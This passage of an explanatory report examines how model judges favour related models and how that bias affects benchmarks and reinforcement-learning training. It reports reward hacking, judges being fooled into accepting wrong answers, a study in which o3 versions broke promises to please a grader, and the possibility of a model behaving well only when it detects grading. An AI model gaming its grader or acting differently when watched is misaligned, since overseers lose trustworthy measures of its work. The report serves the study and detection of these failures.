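| Chatbot Arena conversations | 53,800 | 16.1 → 2.6 | 63% → 68% |
| PPE | 10,200 | 15.0 → 4.8 | 64% → 67% |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 6.8 → 5.2 | 86% → 93% |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 12.0 → 11.9 | 79% → 81% |

The correction reduced the family error sharply on the two large datasets but hardly at all on MT-Bench, where it was fitted to only about 570 labelled pairs. An evaluator with only a few hundred labels should therefore use a simpler correction.

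Only part of the reduction reflects less favouritism. On the two large datasets, the original family error is identical to the original position error, which suggests that both mostly measure the judge's general overconfidence. But CaLLM left a smaller family error than ordinary calibration with the same labels, so part of its correction is specific to groups.

The gain in accuracy may also come from MCGrad learning which answers people prefer. It uses a summary of the answers as well as the human choices, so it can partly replace the judge's assessment with its own prediction. That may be useful, but it isn't the same as removing bias, and the correction will also reproduce any poor judgments in the human labels.

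The experiments tested the correction on new prompts but not specifically on new models, which is another concern for leaderboards. A correction for the Llama family learned from older models might not suit the next Llama model. The evaluator should therefore collect some human labels for each new model before relying on the correction.

### Choosing a remedy

The right remedy depends on how the evaluator will use the scores. An equal bonus for every candidate doesn't affect a ranking, but it can push weak candidates over a pass mark. Tracking progress requires the bias to stay constant, even if it isn't zero.

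| Purpose | With human labels | With judges from several families | With a model's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking candidates | Check the order on a sample from every family. Consider CaLLM with several thousand labelled pairs | Average a balanced panel, and settle close contests with unrelated judges | Look for answers that one judge finds much more predictable than the other judges do |
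| Applying a pass mark | Calibrate the level on human-scored work near the mark, and check each family separately | Use disagreements to choose cases for people to grade, since a panel can't set the standard | Average over the possible grades, so that rounding doesn't decide a close case |
| Tracking progress | Have people grade some new outputs and regrade some old ones each time | Keep the same panel, including an open model with stored weights | Check whether new outputs have become more predictable to the judge |

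For most rankings, a sensible starting point is a small panel of accurate judges from different model families, with each comparison run in both orders. Humans should check a few hundred pairs before evaluators try a complicated correction to the scores.

An evaluator with only one judge and no human labels cannot reliably measure that judge's favouritism on open-ended work. Word swaps and prompting the judge to pick a winner on each criterion may reduce it. The evaluator should describe the ranking as the judge's opinion and avoid claims about small differences between candidates.

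### What to report

Readers need enough detail to check whether similarity bias could have changed the result. An evaluation that uses model judges should report:

- the exact version of every judge and candidate, with its developer, its family and any known distillation or shared base model
- the full prompt, the grading format, the settings, the number of calls per answer and the treatment of ties, failed calls and changes of order
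- the similarity of each judge to each candidate, with the measure and the number of questions behind it
- every judge's average grade for every candidate before any correction, including its grades for its own output
- the ranking with all judges, and again without the judges related to each pair of candidates under comparison
- how often the judges make the same mistakes on work with a reference score, and how many independent judges the panel is worth
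- any edits to the answers, which model made them and how the evaluator checked that quality hadn't changed
- the number and source of human labels, how well the people agreed, and which model families the labelled answers came from
- scores before and after each correction, with results on labelled data that played no part in fitting it
- margins of error that treat each prompt as one observation and allow for uncertainty in the correction

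## Training a model on grades from a related model

A biased grade makes one score wrong in a benchmark, but in training it also changes the model, which then writes the next answers for the judge to grade.

A judge or its relatives can shape a candidate in three ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the candidate learns to reproduce another model's answers word by word, so it picks up that model's habits directly. In *preference training*, often done with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a judge picks the better of two answers, and the candidate becomes more likely to write answers like the winner. In *reinforcement learning*, the candidate trains directly on the judge's grades. A grade carries much less information than a full answer, but over thousands of attempts the candidate can learn whatever the judge rewards.

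### Preference leakage

A developer may train a model on GPT-4o's answers and then use GPT-4o to grade it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether this inflates the grades. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B and of Qwen2.5 14B on each set of answers. They used versions with no earlier instruction training, because that training might have included other models' answers. The three models that had written the answers then judged the trained models against each other on the benchmarks Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

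The *preference leakage score* compares how two teachers grade the same two students. For each student, W is the win rate its own teacher gives it, and A is the average of the win rates from both teachers. The student's inflation is (W − A)/A, and the score is the average inflation of the two students. For example:

| | Win rate from own teacher | Win rate from the other teacher | Average | Inflation |
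|---|---|---|---|---|
| First student | 60% | 50% | 55% | 5/55 = 9.1% |
| Second student | 50% | 40% | 45% | 5/45 = 11.1% |

The score is 10.1%. When the students are about equally good, as here, the score is close to the gap between the teachers' verdicts, which is 10 percentage points. Because the design is crossed, the students' quality can't explain the gap, but we can't tell from the gap how much each teacher contributes to it.

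These are the scores for six pairs of teachers, averaged over the two benchmarks. The researchers added Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a later experiment:

| Teachers, also acting as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.8% | 14.8% |
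| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5% | 0.9% |

The last two pairs showed essentially no effect, and Gemini was in all three of the pairs with the highest scores. When three people compared the students' answers to 100 of the questions, they also found that Gemini favoured its students most and Llama favoured its students least. But a score near zero doesn't mean that both judges are fair, because the score can't detect favouritism they share.

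Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data. They did this only for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the pair with the highest score among the Mistral students:

| Relationship between the judge and the writer of the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% |
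| Same family and series (GPT-4 Turbo judging GPT-4o's student, for example) | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series (GPT-3.5 Turbo judging GPT-4o's student, for example) | 2.8% |

Preferences can therefore pass through an intermediate model with little loss. The older judges were also weaker, which makes the 2.8% less reassuring, since a judge that picks at random scores zero however closely it is related to the writer. Small differences in the table mean little, because rewording the judges' prompt raised one Arena-Hard score from 28.7% to 38.7%.

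When the researchers replaced part of the training set with answers by people or other models, the score fell only in proportion to the amount replaced. They found no share of teacher answers low enough to be clearly safe.

The training method mattered more. Supervised fine-tuning gave a score of 23.6%, and DPO gave 5.2%. Showing the student four of the teacher's answers in the prompt, without any training, gave −2.7%. In the DPO experiment, the students first learned from answers written by people, and the teachers then only picked one answer from each pair. This suggests that copying a teacher's text transfers more of its preferences than learning from its choices does. The result is only weak evidence about a long reinforcement learning run, in which the student keeps adapting to the judge.

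Hiding the student's identity wouldn't help much, because the judges could barely recognise their students' work. They were right 41 to 53% of the time when asked about one answer at a time, but a small classifier trained on the students' answers correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82% of the time. The students had clearly inherited habits, and the judges apparently gave higher grades for those habits without being able to identify their source.

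The remedies had mixed results. When another model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic habits, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting lowered it almost as much, and changing the wording lowered it less. For Llama and Gemini, the best rewrite lowered the score only from 18.8% to 14.5%.

A second test used human-labelled comparisons in which one answer came from a model related to GPT-4. It measured how much more often the judge wrongly favoured the related model's answer than wrongly rejected it. The gap was 17.8 points without a remedy, 18.3 with a warning against bias in the prompt, 18.7 with paraphrasing and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. Only *contextual calibration* reduced the gap substantially, to 7.3 points. This method estimates the bias from similar human-labelled comparisons and subtracts it.

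### What favouritism does to a reward

Reinforcement learning often uses *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). The candidate writes several answers to the same prompt, and the judge gives each one a reward. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If the judge gives every answer from the candidate the same bonus, the bonus cancels out. Rewards of 4, 5, 6 and 7 average 5.5, and adding one point to each raises the average to 6.5 but leaves every advantage unchanged. The exception is when the scale has a maximum score, because a one-point bonus gives a 10 to both an answer that deserves 9 out of 10 and one that deserves 10. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tracks how often all the answers in a group get the same reward, because the candidate can't learn anything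 from such groups.

A constant bonus for related models doesn't cancel out when the judge ranks answers from several models. Suppose a developer wants to train on the best answer to each prompt. A model related to the judge writes an answer that deserves a 6, and an unrelated model writes one that deserves a 6.5. With a one-point bonus, the related model's answer gets a 7 and enters the training data.

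A bonus that grows with likeness causes trouble in both settings. Let

reward = quality + λ × likeness,

where likeness measures how closely one answer resembles the judge's own writing. With λ = 2, two answers might compare like this:

| | Quality | Likeness | Reward with a constant bonus of 1 | Reward with the likeness bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer X | 7.0 | 0.2 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Answer Y | 6.5 | 0.6 | 7.5 | 7.7 |

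The likeness bonus gives the worse answer, Y, the higher grade. If one model wrote both answers, training moves that model towards the style of Y. If two models wrote them, Y goes into the training data. In both cases, the trained model becomes more like the judge. This follows from the definitions, so it shows what a likeness bonus would do but not how large λ is in practice.

The likeness bonus is probably the more realistic of the two. A judge that sees only the text can reward a model's family only through features such as phrasing or layout, which usually vary from one answer to the next.

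Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify a tiny bonus. Suppose four answers are equally good but get bonuses of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as for rewards of 4, 5, 6 and 7. Whole-number grades would hide such small differences, but *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used probability-weighted average scores to get a finer signal. Favouritism could therefore matter most late in training, when the candidate's answers to a prompt are all about equally good.

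### Experiments with related and unrelated judges

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that a judge's relationship to the candidate matters. It examines whether a judge's scores can pass on a trait, such as a preference for one animal over another. In one set of 16 Qwen runs, scores from judges based on the candidate's own model pushed the candidate towards the trait every time. On the same answers, scores from judges in another family pushed it away from the trait in 13 of the 16 runs. The correlations behind these results were only about 0.1 in either direction. Judges from other families detectably changed the answers in only four of the study's 46 conditions, towards the judge's trait in two and away from it in two.

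Related judges don't always do more harm, however. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics problems. The judge saw each solution but not the correct answer, and its weights stayed fixed. These are the results for the smallest candidate, which solved 33% of a separate set of test problems before training, with the three largest judges:

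| Judge | Ability to tell right from wrong (AUC) | Wrong answers accepted, before and late in training | Test problems solved after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (same family) | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 21% |

AUC is the chance that the judge rates a random correct answer above a random wrong one. All three judges became easier to fool as training went on. In one answer that the Qwen judge accepted, a larger candidate got every step right but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

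The related judge was fooled least, but it was also the best judge at the start, so its skill may have outweighed any favouritism. Across the 12 combinations of judge and candidate in Wang's study, better judges tended to be fooled less (rank correlation −0.69). An unrelated judge that is worse at the task could therefore do more harm than the bias it avoids.

*DRT* (2026), which trains models to reason about images and text, also found little difference between judges. Its usual judge was a Qwen model, and repeating the training with judges from other families gave about the same final accuracy. On the same answers, the advantages from the different judges had correlations of 0.88 to 0.90, which leaves about a fifth of the variation unshared. If that variation is random, most of it averages out over training, but if it consistently favours one style, it can accumulate.

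Replacing the judge with a *reward model*, a network trained specifically to output a score, doesn't guarantee neutrality either. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that leading reward models were biased towards the styles of particular models. Using an unrelated reward model may even make training less effective. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), models often failed to improve on other benchmarks when their reward model came from a different base model, even if that reward model was among the best on RewardBench 2 itself. The reason isn't clear, but a reward model may be less reliable on answers unlike those it learned from.

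### Models that grade themselves

A model can also train on its own grades, which is the closest relationship possible between grader and candidate. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes the usual loop. The model writes several answers to each prompt, grades them, and uses DPO to train on the resulting pairs of better and worse answers. The new version then repeats the process, ideally grading more accurately.

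In its theoretical analysis, *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) defines the reward as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its own answer. This rewards an answer only for resembling what the model would already write, with no separate term for quality. Training on it makes probable answers even more probable, which helps only if the model's most probable answers tend to be its best. Pombal and colleagues warn that self-preference can turn self-rewarding training into optimization for the model's own preferences.

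Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, show how much this can matter. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with different rewards and averaged its accuracy over six benchmarks:

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7% |
| The model's own verdicts as a judge | 13.4% |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 33.0% |
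| Two versions of the model combined | 37.5% |
| Correct answers | 38.9% |

Training the model on its own verdicts roughly halved its accuracy. Rewarding agreement with its most common answer helped on average but reinforced confident mistakes. If 10 of the model's 16 answers to a problem share the same wrong result and four are right, the 10 are rewarded and the four aren't, so 14 of the 16 rewards are wrong.

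In a separate experiment with artificial grading errors, rewarding wrong answers did more damage than failing to reward the same number of right ones. Favouritism mostly produces the first kind of error, which was the more damaging one in this experiment.

These results don't isolate the effect of similarity. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model may be a poor judge, and the study didn't compare it with an equally poor judge from another family. The good result from two versions of the same model also suggests that a judge can break the loop without being entirely unrelated to the model it grades. The two versions learned from different problems, and their disagreements helped identify confident mistakes.

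### A supervisor that makes different mistakes can teach more

Similarity between two models may also limit what one can learn from the other. Goel and colleagues trained strong models (the students) on labels from weaker ones (the supervisors). They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and tested all 12 pairs on 15 language tasks. They first trained each supervisor on the task, so it started out more accurate than the student on average.

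Students gained more when their mistakes differed from their supervisor's. The correlation between CAPA, the measure of shared errors, and the student's gain was −0.85. Much of this correlation came from differences in accuracy, since a supervisor that is much more accurate than its student can improve it more and also agrees with it less. Controlling for the accuracy gap weakened the correlation to −0.35, which was still statistically significant.

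The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, which was higher than their supervisors' 79.2%. Training on the correct answers instead raised it to 86.3%. The researchers then looked at questions that the supervisor got right but a student trained on correct answers got wrong. Students trained on the supervisor's labels got 42.2% of these right, so they had learned something from the supervisor that the correct answers hadn't taught them.

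A supervisor with the same knowledge as its student couldn't provide this. But the experiment used labels for questions with known answers, not grades for essays. Like the judging half of the study, it also found only a correlation. Still, the result is a reason to try a dissimilar supervisor of similar accuracy.

### Learning to please the grader

Besides resembling its grader, a candidate can raise its grades by learning to work out what the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

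Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise and breaking it to finish a coding task.

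| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the model's beliefs about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The grader didn't have to resemble o3 for this to happen. A model could seek rewards from a unit test or a person in the same way, and it could also drift towards its judge's style without any beliefs about the judge.

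Similarity bias and reward-seeking therefore need different remedies. Replacing a related judge with an unrelated one may reduce similarity bias, but a reward-seeking model could adapt to the new judge. It might also behave well whenever it detects signs of grading, so good scores from a second judge wouldn't rule out reward-seeking.

### Monitoring a training run

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) points out that the training judge's scores will rise whether the model improves or just learns the judge's quirks. To tell whether training is working, a developer therefore needs measurements that aren't part of the reward.

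An unrelated judge should grade saved versions of the model, called *checkpoints*, on prompts that aren't in the training data. Using a different judge from the one in training isn't enough if the two are related. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026), Qwen3-8B gave the rewards and Qwen3-32B evaluated the results, but both judges may have favored the same kinds of answers. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) is a better example. It trained a Qwen model with a Qwen judge, used Claude Opus 4.7 for the main evaluation, and checked the training judge's scores against those of DeepSeek-V3.2.

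The useful number is the rise in the training judge's pass rate that the other measure doesn't confirm:

unconfirmed rise = (change in the training judge's pass rate) − (change in the independent pass rate).

If the training judge's pass rate rises from 60% to 75% while the unrelated judge's rises from 58% to 63%, 10 points of the 15-point rise are unconfirmed. *SeekJudge* (2026), which trains models to operate computers, used rule-based checks as its independent measure. Over 75 training steps, the unconfirmed rise averaged 4.2 points with its own judge and 25.0 points with another judge, CUAJudge. Rule-based checks are preferable to a second judge wherever the task allows them.

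At every checkpoint, the developer can calculate the candidate's CAPA with the training judge on a fixed set of questions, and measure how predictable the candidate's answers are to that judge. Both measures need a comparison with unrelated models, because more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. If CAPA with the training judge rises by 0.15 and CAPA with three unrelated models rises by 0.12 on average, only 0.03 of the rise is specific to the training judge. The developer should keep the training judge on one version throughout, or link it to its replacement through an anchor set.

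Liu and colleagues found that a second model judge isn't enough, which is a reason to have people read the answers as well. Some of their candidates got high scores from the training judge, a stronger judge and a public benchmark by writing answers that deceived all three. The researchers discovered this only when they read the answers. The stronger judge had also helped to train the training judge, so it wasn't independent.

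People should compare answers from the current checkpoint with answers from the starting model, without knowing which is which. As with a benchmark, this takes a few hundred randomly chosen pairs. They should also read some of the answers the two judges disagree about most, but leave these out of the win rate because they aren't typical.

The developer should set a stopping rule before training starts, with a threshold larger than the measurement noise. If the unconfirmed rise has a standard deviation of 0.7 per prompt, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, then its standard error over 500 prompts is 0.7/√500, or 3.1 points. A reasonable rule is to stop training if the unconfirmed rise exceeds about 6 points at two consecutive checkpoints, or if people no longer prefer the new answers to those of the last checkpoint they reviewed. Where correct answers exist, the developer can also stop when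 the training judge becomes less accurate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) defines reward hacking as this drop in accuracy.

The automatic checks need to be frequent. In Wang's experiments, judges began to accept many more wrong answers after 13 to 49 training steps, so a check every 100 steps would have come too late. Human checks can be less frequent, with an extra one whenever the automatic checks show a possible problem.

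Similarity helps to explain why the scores have separated:

| Training judge's scores | Unrelated judge's scores | Extra similarity to the training judge | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | None | Real improvement, or a taste that both judges share | Continue if people agree |
| Rising | Rising | Growing | Improvement mixed with drift towards the judge | Have people compare checkpoints before continuing |
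| Rising | Flat or falling | Growing | Drift towards the judge | Return to an earlier checkpoint and change the judge |
| Rising | Flat or falling | None | The candidate is exploiting a weakness in the judge | Return to an earlier checkpoint and use a more accurate judge or checkable tasks |

If the developer uses the unrelated judge to decide when to stop training or which checkpoint to keep, that judge's score for the chosen checkpoint will tend to be a little too high, because its scores influenced the choice. The final evaluation should therefore use new prompts and either human ratings or a third judge unrelated to the other two.
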